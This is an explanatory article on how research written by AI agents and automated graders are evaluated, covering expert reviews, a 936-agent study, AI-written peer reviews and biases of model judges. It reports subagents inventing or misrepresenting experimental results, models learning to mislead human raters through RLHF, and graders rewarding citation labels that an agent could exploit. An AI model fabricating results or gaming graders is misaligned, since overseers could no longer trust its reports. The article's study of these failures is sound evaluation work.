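Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the detector paper and found a gap in its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen also recognised the detector that the agent recommended as either a published method or part of another one, but could not tell which because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. The detector beat two established methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, its AUROC (a measure of detection on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, and the agent did not test the established methods on those changes.

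Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments. They also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Africa thought it was worth knowing the result that a model can take on the style associated with misaligned behaviour without giving misaligned answers.

### Could the reviewers have been biased?

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have affected the grades. The reviewers are also co-authors of the study, and the core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

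Africa's review shows how reviewers' preference for their own approach might affect their judgment. In a side comment not meant for a real review, Africa writes that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". An agent that took a different but equally good approach could receive the same complaint.

Nguyen, however, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, and still gave the paper the lowest possible score because it jumped from that to a general claim. Another specialist could also check the main objections in both reviews, such as the circular measure and the resemblance to published methods. Bias may have lowered each score by a point, but it probably doesn't explain two clear rejections. Outsiders can test this more fully for the persona paper, because the team withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the detector question while the original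 study remained unpublished.

### What the logs added

The agents' logs help to show whether a bad paper came from a lack of time, money or judgment. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining time refining a negative result. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, so a larger budget alone would probably not have fixed the papers.

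The logs also contain five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent had instructions to double-check such work and caught the problem each time, so these errors never reached the finished paper. Someone who reads only the paper can't tell how much it depended on that check. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better.

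Reading logs also involves judgment. The team admits that it may have noticed expected failures more readily than unexpected ones, and its co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on an early belief.

The team repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether the choice of model or software explained the result. This agent managed its budget differently and used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It did better in finding and using a dataset with real changes, but the team again judged its experiments too small and its contribution not new.

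The runs are also a small test of automated graders, because the agents had to seek AI reviews of their drafts. A subagent that saw only the PDF and a review form never accepted a draft, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms. For the detector paper, it noted that six failed statistics do not establish that the approach has no advantage, which is essentially Nguyen's point. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones and mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool that recommended acceptance of early drafts.

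Both papers were poor, so a grader that rejects everything would have done as well as the subagent. The result therefore doesn't show that the subagent can recognise poor research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. A proper test would also include papers that experts accept.

### High marks for rigour from judges that read only the text

A much larger study appeared in November 2026. On alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 papers. Times Higher Education reports that people set the broad themes, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, where they often corrected their own claims in public.

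The study compared the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without showing the judges which were which. These judges were language models. According to the Russian report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and a comparable set of human ones, with these averages out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
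|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on rigour looks large, but how to interpret it depends on what the judges could see. The study describes the models' ratings of novelty and significance as based on text. If the judges scored rigour the same way, a score of 9.02 shows that the papers described careful experiments, but not that the code carried them out. The study also found that when evaluation relied on the manuscript alone, agents overlooked errors in experimental code and often overstated null findings.

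In the final week, one of the laboratories set up a *Journal of Agent Research*, whose AI reviewers ran the submitted code and checked the data. They caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases after important review comments were tested by rerunning code and consulting the data.

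That figure reached Báo Mới through a Vietnamese news agency and an Israeli science website, and the wording doesn't make clear whose conclusions changed. If they were the papers' conclusions, about half of the papers that had drawn serious criticism did not hold up. If they were the reviewers' conclusions, about half of the serious criticisms were wrong. Either way, the text alone left about even odds that a criticism was right, and running the code settled the question. The figure doesn't imply that half of all 936 papers are wrong, because it covers only the 156 cases, in which a reviewer had already raised an important point.

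On novelty, human papers scored an average of only 0.4 points out of 10 higher than the agents' papers. Yet the study also reports that 89% of human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. *Times Higher Education* doesn't say whether people or models made this classification. If it is roughly right, the judges' scores greatly understate the difference, perhaps partly because the judges also gave credit for new combinations of familiar parts.

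The larger difference fits the agents' choice of topics. According to the study, agents without human direction clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. The difference also fits a human reviewer's impression from outside the study. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped review submissions to a conference for AI-led research, found the papers she saw technically correct but not interesting, as Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports. One reviewer's impression of some papers is weak evidence, though she read them as a scientist in the field would.

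The study also has not been peer reviewed and covers only computational research. The laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, so the agents' high marks may partly reflect human help that nobody has fully verified.

### When a model writes the review

If models can grade papers, their reviews should compare well with those of human experts. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University tested this with rapidPeer, a service that gives academics a double-blind review of a draft before they send it to a journal. Times Higher Education reports that they had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent for each of 134 human reviews, which covered 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review in each pair was better. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly selected pairs by the same criteria.

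GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair, and the editors chose it in 87% of their judgments. King and Worthington, who call the results "unambiguous", also report that the AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and the identification of weaknesses.

The human reviews were a strong baseline. RapidPeer pays its reviewers well, and King and Worthington say journal editors have called the reviews among the best they have seen. King also expected the study to justify human reviewing, and its result threatens a service his own institute invented.

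Ten pairs of reviews are weaker evidence than the headline 87% suggests. If all three editors judged every pair, they made 30 judgments, and 26 of 30 would give the reported 87%. Treating those judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 95%. But they are not independent, because three editors reading the same two reviews are likely to react to the same strengths. If the editors always agreed, the study would have only ten independent observations, and nine wins out of ten would give an interval of about 60% to 98%.

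Even the wider interval lies above 50%, so editors like these would probably prefer the AI review more often than not for papers like these. The sample is too small to show whether the advantage holds for both statistical and qualitative papers, or in each of the seven areas separately. Three editors are also too few to show how other editors would judge.

The model's 100% is harder to interpret than the editors' 87%. It is based on far more pairs, but a judge that always picks the same side gives no information about which human reviews are good. On the ten shared pairs, the editors apparently preferred the human review in about four of their 30 judgments, and GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in each of those cases. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the writer, which avoids the most obvious form of favouritism. The two models could still favour the same kind of prose,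 and models from different companies gave strongly correlated scores in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

The comparison also concerns the quality of the review rather than whether its criticisms are correct. A judge who has not worked through the paper may prefer a thorough, well-organised review that misreads a key table. King says that AI review is also more accurate. A direct test of accuracy would have a specialist check each criticism against the paper.

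King and Worthington warn about the effect of AI reviews on science as a whole. They cite research showing that AI tends toward conventional and majority ideas, and worry that its reviews could push papers toward the same arguments and conclusions. King also asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". These concerns matter more for papers written by agents, which already tend to stay close to existing work, because a reviewer that shares this tendency is unlikely to object to it.

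The paper still proposes that some journals stop using human reviews routinely. An editor would read the submission, an AI review and the author's reply, and would ask for a human review only if necessary. This keeps a person in charge, but the editor would have to recognise which papers need a specialist. Nguyen identified the detector as a published method because of long experience in that narrow field, and a general editor might not see any reason to ask for a specialist's review.

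### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics is the field where a program can do most of the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, some with proofs in a formal language that a program can check step by step. If the program accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions, so no reviewer has to look for gaps in the argument, which is often the slowest part of refereeing.

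A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Suppose a manuscript states a theorem about a class of equations, but a mistake in the formal definition leaves the class empty. The program will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to no equations. The proof also doesn't show whether the result is new or important, or whether the explanation around it would help another mathematician. If a manuscript has no formal proof, human readers have to check its correctness too.

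Most research has no equivalent of a formal proof. Rerunning an experiment's code comes closest, but it confirms only that the code produces the reported numbers. In the persona paper, the word counts could be reproducible and still measure the wrong thing.

### What whole-paper review finds that rubric items miss

Both human reviewers in the shadow evaluations answered "yes" to the form's question about whether the paper had adequately addressed its limitations. Nguyen also praised the detector paper's honesty. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result. These papers could have scored respectably on a rubric with items for stated limitations, reproducible results and a survey of earlier work, although both experts considered them unpublishable.

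The worst faults lay in how parts of a paper related to each other. The detector paper may have reported each failed experiment correctly, and the error appeared only when the agent drew a general conclusion from all of them. Similarly, a reader can notice the conflict between the main text and the appendix only by reading both. A grader that checks one claim at a time can approve every claim and miss such faults.

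The AI reviews of the agents' drafts contained many of the right criticisms, but the experts knew which ones were fatal. Rubric weights are meant to express the relative importance of faults, and they work if whoever writes the rubric foresees the fault. Few people would think to write an item such as "does not infer that a method is impossible from a few failed attempts" before seeing that mistake in a paper.

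Once an expert has found a fault, though, writing a rubric item for it is easy. A reviewer of the hospital's summaries on appointment reminders might notice that an agent treats two small trials that found no effect as proof that reminders don't work for older patients. The hospital can add an item about this mistake to its rubric, and an automated grader can then look for it in every later summary. Expert review of a few whole reports is therefore useful even when experts can't read them all, provided somebody turns their reasons into instructions for the grader. Someone will still need to read reports to find new kinds of fault.

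The same few reviews cannot show how often agents succeed. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail on both questions a quarter of the time. If the two questions had been a random sample, two rejections would rule out only success rates above about 78% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 10% would take 29 straight rejections. But the questions were not random, because the team chose ambitious work at the level of a top conference. Agents may do much better on routine questions.

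The manuscripts, code and data for the 936 papers are public, so specialists could estimate the share of sound papers by reviewing a random sample and running each paper's code. With a sample of 30, the margin of error would be up to 18 percentage points. That is wide, but the estimate would apply to a known set of papers and be based on judgments by people who had checked more than the text.

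## Controlled experiments: regrading the same work and altering one feature

Africa and Nguyen each graded a paper once, so their reviews don't show whether they would have given the same scores a month later, or whether a tidier presentation would have earned another point. Researchers can test for consistency by having people or models grade an unchanged text again. To test the effect of presentation, they can change one feature of a text, such as its length or its citations, keep the substance the same and see whether the grade changes.

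### The same idea after three weeks

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to grade research ideas on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. The participants worked in six departments, from sociology to biomedical engineering, and 21 were faculty members. Each time they read seven ideas, six generated by a language model and one from a published paper by somebody else in their field. They scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

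The human-written idea was the same on both occasions. A language model had put it in the same format as the other six ideas. The order of the ideas changed, and nobody told the participants that one would be repeated.

The intraclass correlation between the two overall scores for this idea was 0.586, with a 95% interval from 0.348 to 0.759. Roughly 59% of the variation in scores carried over from one occasion to the next. The standard error of a single score was about 1.6 points. The difference between two scores contains the error of both, so its standard deviation is √2 × 1.6, or about 2.2 points. At the 95% level, noise alone can produce a difference of up to 1.96 standard deviations, or about 4.4 points, so a researcher who gives an idea 4 in May and 8 in June may not have changed their mind.

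Scores for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but this was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.12). Under different rules for removing outliers, the rise was between 0.31 and 0.48 points, and only some of those results were significant. In a separate group, 24 researchers rated all seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by just 0.13 points, which was also not significant. The data support inconsistency in individual researchers' scores much more firmly than the shared drift suggested by the paper's title.

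Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so a group can detect a smaller shift than one person can. If the errors are independent, the smallest detectable shift is 4.4 points divided by the square root of the number of regraded scores. Five experts who each regrade one unchanged summary could detect a shift of about 2 points. If they each regraded ten, they could detect a shift of about 0.6 points.

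People seem to have kept the same view of what makes a good idea but read the same text differently the second time. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall score and found no significant change in these weights. The time of day, the number of days between the two occasions and the quality of the preceding ideas didn't explain the inconsistency either. People's agreement with their own earlier ratings ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for social and legal acceptability. The two least consistent qualities were also the only two rated on a three-point scale, which may account for part of that range.

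It is unclear how far this applies to finished reports. The participants spent about four minutes on each idea, and an idea has no results to check. A report gives graders more evidence on which to base a consistent judgment, but it also contains many more passages that a grader may notice once and miss when regrading months later.

### A gain that disappeared after correction

Between the two occasions, the Duke team calibrated an automated grader to the first set of human scores, as a team with a research agent might do. The calibrated grader then chose six new ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first six, but the unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44 points. The team subtracted each participant's change on the human idea from the change on the machine's ideas, which left a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77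 to 0.45. Because many ideas appeared in both rounds, the team also looked at those that appeared in only one, where the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was transient, which is too strong because the interval also includes the full 0.29 points. The correction relies on one repeated idea per person, and a single score is noisy. This design would have needed about 280 participants to produce an interval just narrow enough to separate a gain of 0.29 from zero. Repeating several ideas per person would have reduced that number.

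The study still supports the more modest warning that, without the repeated idea, the team could easily have reported an improvement from data that are equally compatible with no improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future studies give some participants ideas from the uncalibrated grader on the second occasion. Any common drift would then affect both groups equally, so researchers would not have to estimate it.

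### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS tested whole committees by sending about 10% of submissions to two committees that worked independently. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the organisers' report on the 2021 experiment, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. But of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. In 2014, a second committee would also have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

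The two figures are consistent because most submissions are rejected. They imply that both committees accepted about 99 papers and both rejected about 580. If each committee had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of them, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees agreed more often than that, with a kappa of about 0.34, but a paper accepted by one committee still had only an even chance of being accepted by the other.

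Each of these verdicts came from several reviewers who could discuss the paper, so discussion evidently doesn't remove the inconsistency. The report also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Committees seem better at recognising weak papers than at choosing among good ones. Reviewers' quality scores didn't correlate with citations seven years later among the papers accepted in 2014, but they did among the rejected papers. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which weakens any correlation. But the pattern matches Hwang and colleagues' result, in which experts agreed far more often when comparing the best system with the worst than when comparing the two best. A hospital can probably trust its panel more to reject poor summaries than to pick the best of five good ones.

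### When the provider replaces the grader

An automated grader's scores can change when its provider replaces the model, even though the grader doesn't get tired or read new papers between January and June. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models' scores for the same student essays before and after such upgrades. One upgrade within the same model family moved the scores by up to 13% of the scale. A shift of that size would be 1.3 points on the Duke study's 0–10 scale, three times the average shift among the researchers. Comparing scores on just 20 unchanged essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts in the essay study.

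Regrading a text many times and averaging the scores gives a more stable result, but the average still reflects the model's own standard. Two models in the study tracked human scores equally well, yet their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

The study also tested whether one call should score every quality, a question on which Anthropic has given conflicting advice. When a model gave all its scores in one call, a good or bad general impression affected each of them. Separate calls halved this effect. The result is exploratory and comes from essays, which are shorter and more uniform than research reports, but it is still a reason to try separate calls first if the individual scores matter and not only their average.

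### Citations that add no information

Citations are the feature most specific to research reports. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built TraceJudgeBench to test whether automated graders reward the appearance of citations. They wrote two answers to each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article. One answer also had source titles, citation markers or a block that repeated the evidence, but both contained the same facts and conclusion, so the right verdict is a tie.

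GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. GPT-5.5 never chose the plain answer, and Claude did in 0.2%.

To find the cause, Zhao, Wang and Chen added each part of the decoration separately. Source titles alone and the complete set had the two strongest effects. Extra words without citations, or extra evidence without source labels, could not explain the preference. When the graders gave reasons, they often described the decorated answer as better supported or easier to trace.

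Citations in a real report often let the reader check claims, so a hospital manager may reasonably prefer a summary with sources. But a grader that responds to the citation label gives the same credit to a source that doesn't support the claim, and perhaps to a fabricated one, like those that Rao and colleagues found. An agent that learns from this grader's scores could raise them more by adding citations than by reading the sources.

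### When removing a bias removes a real difference

The obvious remedy is to tell the grader to ignore citations. Zhao, Wang and Chen tried five prompts, from a plain request for the better answer to a strict rule against rewarding presentation. With the strictest prompt, the graders stopped preferring the decorated answer and correctly called these pairs ties.

The researchers then wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the decorated one left out a necessary step in the argument. Two people independently preferred the complete, plain answer in 91 of these pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude always chose the complete answer. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it in only 2% of comparisons and Claude in 11%, and they called almost all the others ties.

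The drop looks dramatic, but the strictest prompt told the graders to call a tie if both conclusions were correct, even if the supporting detail differed. They did as they were told. The next strictest prompt is better evidence, since it allowed them to use missing support as a tie-breaker:

| Grader, with the second-strictest prompt | Chose the more complete answer, HotpotQA | Chose the more complete answer, FinQA |
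|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 79.0% | 46% |

FinQA consists of questions about company finances, and the weaker answers in its 50 pairs skipped a step in the calculation. The loss depends on both the model and the material, so a team can't predict its own loss from another team's results.

In these results, the bias decided comparisons between equal or nearly equal answers but did not overturn moderate differences in quality. On pairs with moderate differences, the plain prompt worked better than the strict ones. A check for obvious mistakes wouldn't have revealed this, because graders with stricter prompts still chose correct over incorrect answers at least 93% of the time. A team that changes its prompt to remove a bias therefore needs two sets of test pairs, one with no difference in quality and one with a small difference that experts have confirmed.

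Zhao, Wang and Chen also tested a two-call method. In the first call, a model reduces both answers to a plain record of their conclusions, supporting facts and missing steps. In the second, the model compares these records without seeing the original answers. On the HotpotQA pairs with a missing step, five models chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time, at more than five times the cost of a single call. Zhao, Wang and Chen concede that the model may do much of the judging in the first call, because it has to notice what is missing. The method may work less well on a 20-page report, where the record would be long and could leave out something important.

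### Length and order

Length affects grades in ordinary use as well as in constructed tests. In the field experiment *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), pairs of people wrote documents with AI's help. On one task, an automated grader scored pairs who had to follow a set procedure about 5 points lower than other pairs. Adjusting for word count removed a third of this difference.

The adjustment can't show whether the grader liked longer documents for their length or for their extra content. A direct test is to add words without adding content, as one variant in TraceJudgeBench does. But if a third of a measured effect may be due to length, a comparison of two research agents should at least report the length of their outputs.

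The automated grader in this experiment also scored documents 4.9 points higher than human raters did, but the difference was about the same in both groups, so the comparison between the groups was still valid.

The effect of order is simpler to test. A grader that compares two reports may favour whichever comes first, so the usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, swapping the reports the second time. If the grader picks the first report both times, its verdict is not evidence of which report is better. TraceJudgeBench also includes pairs of identical answers, where any preference must come from position. These pairs help distinguish a general preference for one position from a preference that appears only when one answer has citations.

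### Does a model favour its own family?

Teams often use one company's models both to write and to grade. The simplest test for favouritism compares the scores a model gives its own output with those it gives others' output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this test is flawed because the model's own output may really be better.

Suppose a grader gives 8 to a report by its own model and 6 to a rival's report, while outside graders give them 7.5 and 6. The outsiders see a 1.5-point difference in quality, so the remaining half point of the grader's two-point gap is favouritism. *Beyond the Surface* uses reference judgments in place of the outsiders' scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of other models and compares how the grader and the panel rank the same answer.

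All eight graders in that study, which used medical questions, ranked their own answers higher than the outside models did. The answers in the main test carried no names, and adding names changed the effect by only about 8%. So the models seem to favor the kind of answer they would write themselves, whether or not the answers are labeled. Removing the author's name from a report is still sensible, but it does very little to reduce this bias.

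Rubrics don't reliably remove self-preference either, and seven of the eight graders showed it with or without one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference grew with the length of the output on two of its test sets, health and programming. The paper suggests that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which leaves more room for bias. Research reports are much longer than most test answers, so grading them may be more prone to self-preference, but a trend seen over a few paragraphs can't be safely extrapolated to 50 pages.

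A grader's preference for its own output can extend to related models, but not every grader has this preference. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders tended to score other models from their own family higher, while Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, marked its own output down. These are old models, and the direction may differ for current ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this family effect in panels where no model grades its own output but some grade a related model's. If every grader on the panel scores every system, the researchers can estimate the effect without expert scores for each answer.

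The easiest safeguard for a team with one research agent is to use a grader from another company, as King and Worthington did, and to compare its grades with people's to reveal any preferences the models share.

### Are people fooled by the same features?

People can clearly be misled, as the human grader in *PseudoBench* was by polished reports on pseudoscience. Zhang and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding it for answers people approve of. A model can earn this reward with correct answers or with errors that people don't notice.

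TraceJudgeBench may not show that people are less swayed by citations than models are, although it first appears to. It includes 100 pairs of answers with the same conclusion and evidence, in which the plain answer is only slightly more specific. Given the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the weaker, decorated answer about half the time. The two human annotators, both graduate students, mostly called these pairs ties.

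But the annotators and GPT-5.5 got different instructions. The annotators answered a list of questions, including whether the citations added any real information. GPT-5.5 only had to choose the better answer, and it stopped rewarding citations when a prompt warned against them. The annotators had an estimated eight hours for 400 pairs, or 72 seconds per pair, which may be enough to judge a short answer but not to check a report's sources.

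A fair test would give people and models the same pairs of answers with the same plain request. I suspect hurried people would also favour the decorated answer, because a source label normally signals that somebody checked. Unlike the models, people can open the source, but this helps only if they have time.

### A score that the grader has already seen

A number can influence a judgment even when it contains no information. Psychologists call this anchoring, which is unrelated to the anchors (regraded outputs) described earlier. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests for it in automated graders that score answers from 0 to 5. Some graders are shown only the answer. Others are also told that the answer is a revision. A third group is told the same thing and also shown an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random, so it should not affect the grade.

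The study concludes that earlier scores make the grader less independent. All the invented scores were below the test's pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise grades as much as a low one lowers them.

An earlier score also affects the reasons that a grader gives. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 research outputs from the allied health professions and told some of them the score that experts had agreed on. The models' own scores became more accurate, and they didn't simply copy the number. But when models corrected a wrong score after seeing the experts' score, the arguments in their reviews tended to change too. The reviews were more reliable at covering the strengths that experts had found than the weaknesses. A team that shows its grader the experts' score can't treat the grader's explanation as independent support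 for that score.

Scored examples, a common way to calibrate a grader, can have a similar effect. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models graded physics essays. Their average error against the human marks was 13.42 without guidance, 12.86 with a marking scheme, and 3.16 when they also saw marked examples, which is less than the typical difference between two human markers (6.84). Yet the models' ranking of the essays had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.03), so they had learned which marks people usually give without being able to tell which essays deserved them.

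The human markers' rankings also hardly agreed with one another (0.05), so the models had no reliable order to learn. A team that reported only the average error would have concluded that the calibration worked very well.

Evidence on how seeing a machine's grade affects people is less direct. In the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, experts seldom kept their own verdict after seeing the machine's, but no comparison group regraded the passages without seeing it. Some of those experts would have changed their minds anyway, judging by the Duke results, and others may have recognised a real mistake.

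An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly raising or lowering the machine grades that people see. Suppose people give the same reports an average grade of 5.8 when shown a machine grade of 4, and 6.6 when shown an 8. The human grade then rises by 0.8 points for a 4-point rise in the machine grade, which is a pull of 0.2.

Even a modest pull would distort calibration. If *h* is the grade a person would give alone, *m* the machine's grade and *w* the pull, the recorded grade is

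recorded grade = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m*.

Suppose an expert's independent grade, *h*, and the machine's grade, *m*, vary equally and have a correlation of 0.50. If seeing *m* moves the expert's recorded grade 30% of the way from *h* to *m*, the correlation between the recorded grade and *m* rises to 0.73. The automated grader would appear to match experts far better without having improved. The simplest protection is to have experts submit their grades before they see the machine's. If a programme wants to let them revise their grades afterward, it can record both versions and use the first for calibration.

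### Work that experts cannot fully check

All these experiments depend on somebody being able to recognise the better output, which may stop being possible as agents produce longer and more technical work. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose that people judge only specific alleged errors instead of whole answers.

In their method, one model writes a question and answers it. If the other models show an error in that answer or a defect in the question, the question is dropped. Otherwise another model answers it, and the model that wrote the question either accepts the answer or points to an error and gives evidence, such as a counterexample. The two models can debate the alleged error. Models that took no part then vote on it, and a person decides if the vote is not unanimous. An answer counts as correct if no alleged error is upheld.

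Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. The human part took people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science about 90 hours. The resulting ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their rankings on three established mathematics tests. These correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly.

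When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each model in turn, the ranking stayed almost the same, even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. GPT-3.5 could not have answered most of the questions, but it could apparently tell whether a specific objection was right. If future systems surpass people in the same way, people may still be able to judge work that they couldn't produce or fully follow. This is an argument by analogy, and mathematics is a favourable case for it.

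The method suits some faults in a research report well. If the hospital's summary leaves out a large trial, a critic can name the trial, and anyone can look it up. A wrong figure is just as easy to demonstrate. Unfair weighting is harder to demonstrate, because no single passage proves that a summary gives two small trials too little attention. Marro and colleagues warn against using the method where people dispute what counts as correct, and mention policy analysis as an open question.

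The method also can't find a fault that no critic raises. If no model identifies the missing trial, the summary passes. Unanimous votes are also a risk, because no person checks them and the models may all make the same mistake. A hospital that adopted the method would need to give its experts the disputes, a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, and some of the summaries that drew no criticism.

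## Measurement theory: separating the rater from the report

An experimenter can keep a text the same and change one thing about it. In a running programme, the agent, the questions and the raters may all change between January and June, so a team that sees its average score move has to work out why. Measurement theory starts from a simple model of a score:

score = quality of the report + severity of the rater + noise.

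Suppose a summary deserves 7 out of 10. A harsh rater with a severity of −0.8 grades it on a generous day, which adds 0.3 of noise, and records 6.5. The noise varies from one grading to the next and averages out to zero, while the rater's severity stays the same.

Automated graders are inconsistent, and they also differ steadily in severity. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured the inconsistency of models' ratings on several language tasks. Apollo Research (2026) tested models on coding sessions with deliberately inserted failures and found steady differences between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, judged failures more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus did.

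Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the model to an agent graded in batches over time. Each batch has an average quality, and the ways in which single outputs differ from that average count as noise. Averaging the scores gives

batch average = average quality + sum of (each rater's share of the batch × that rater's severity) + average noise.

The last term shrinks as the batch grows. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the noise in the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.15. The severity term doesn't shrink, so scoring a larger batch only measures the raters' harshness more precisely.

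### A better agent with a lower score

Suppose rater A grades every report in January and gives an average of 7.0. By June the agent has improved by 0.3 points, but a new rater, B, who scores 0.8 points lower than A, grades half the reports:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, on A's scale | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| A's average score | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| B's average score | – | 6.5 |
| B's share of the reports | 0% | 50% |
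| Raw average | 7.0 | 6.9 |

The agent's average has fallen even though the agent has improved, because B's arrival lowers the average by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points, more than the gain of 0.3. The average falls whenever B grades more than 37.5% of the batch. A team that looks only at raw averages might undo the change that improved its agent. In Zhang and Esposito's actual ratings of a job-interview agent, a stricter new reviewer hid an improvement about as large as the effect of the reviewer's arrival.

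### How overlap reveals severity

The June batch is enough to correct the average. Both raters graded reports by the same agent from the same month, so if the reports were assigned at random, the gap between 6.5 and 7.3 must come from the raters. Adding half of B's 0.8-point shortfall to the June average puts it on A's scale, at 7.3.

Having both raters grade the same reports is more efficient, because differences in quality between the reports then cancel. Suppose true quality varies between reports with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and each grading adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.0. If A and B both grade the same 30 reports, the standard error of the difference between their mean grades is about 0.26 points. If they each grade 30 different reports, it is about 0.40, and they would need to grade about 73 each to reduce it to 0.26.

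Even with 30 shared reports, the correction is quite uncertain. It adds half of B's estimated severity, so its 95% margin of error is about 0.25 points, nearly as large as the improvement itself. If A graded part of every batch, the team can also track A's scores alone, which need no correction. Zhang and Esposito do this as a check.

Raters can be compared even if they don't all grade the same batch. Suppose A and B grade some of the same reports in January, B and C do so in March, and C and D in June. If B scores 0.8 lower than A, C scores 0.5 higher than B, and D scores 0.2 lower than C, then D scores 0.5 lower than A. The team can therefore put D's grades on A's scale even if A left in February. Each link in the chain adds error, so with a standard error of 0.26 per link, the comparison of D with A has a standard error of about 0.45.

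If a link is missing, the comparison is impossible. Suppose the hospital replaces its whole panel in May and the old and new raters never grade the same batch. A higher average in June could then mean better reports or more lenient raters, and further grading by the new panel could not show which. Economists face the same problem when they separate a worker's contribution to wages from an employer's. They can do it only for firms linked by workers who moved between them.

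Zhang and Esposito list two conditions for the correction to work. Within a batch, who grades a report must not depend on how difficult its question is. If B is a cardiologist and gets all the cardiology questions, and the agent is bad at cardiology, the model will overestimate B's harshness. Each grader's severity must also stay constant over time. Comparing batches further requires that the questions remain similar, because harder questions in June would make the agent look worse.

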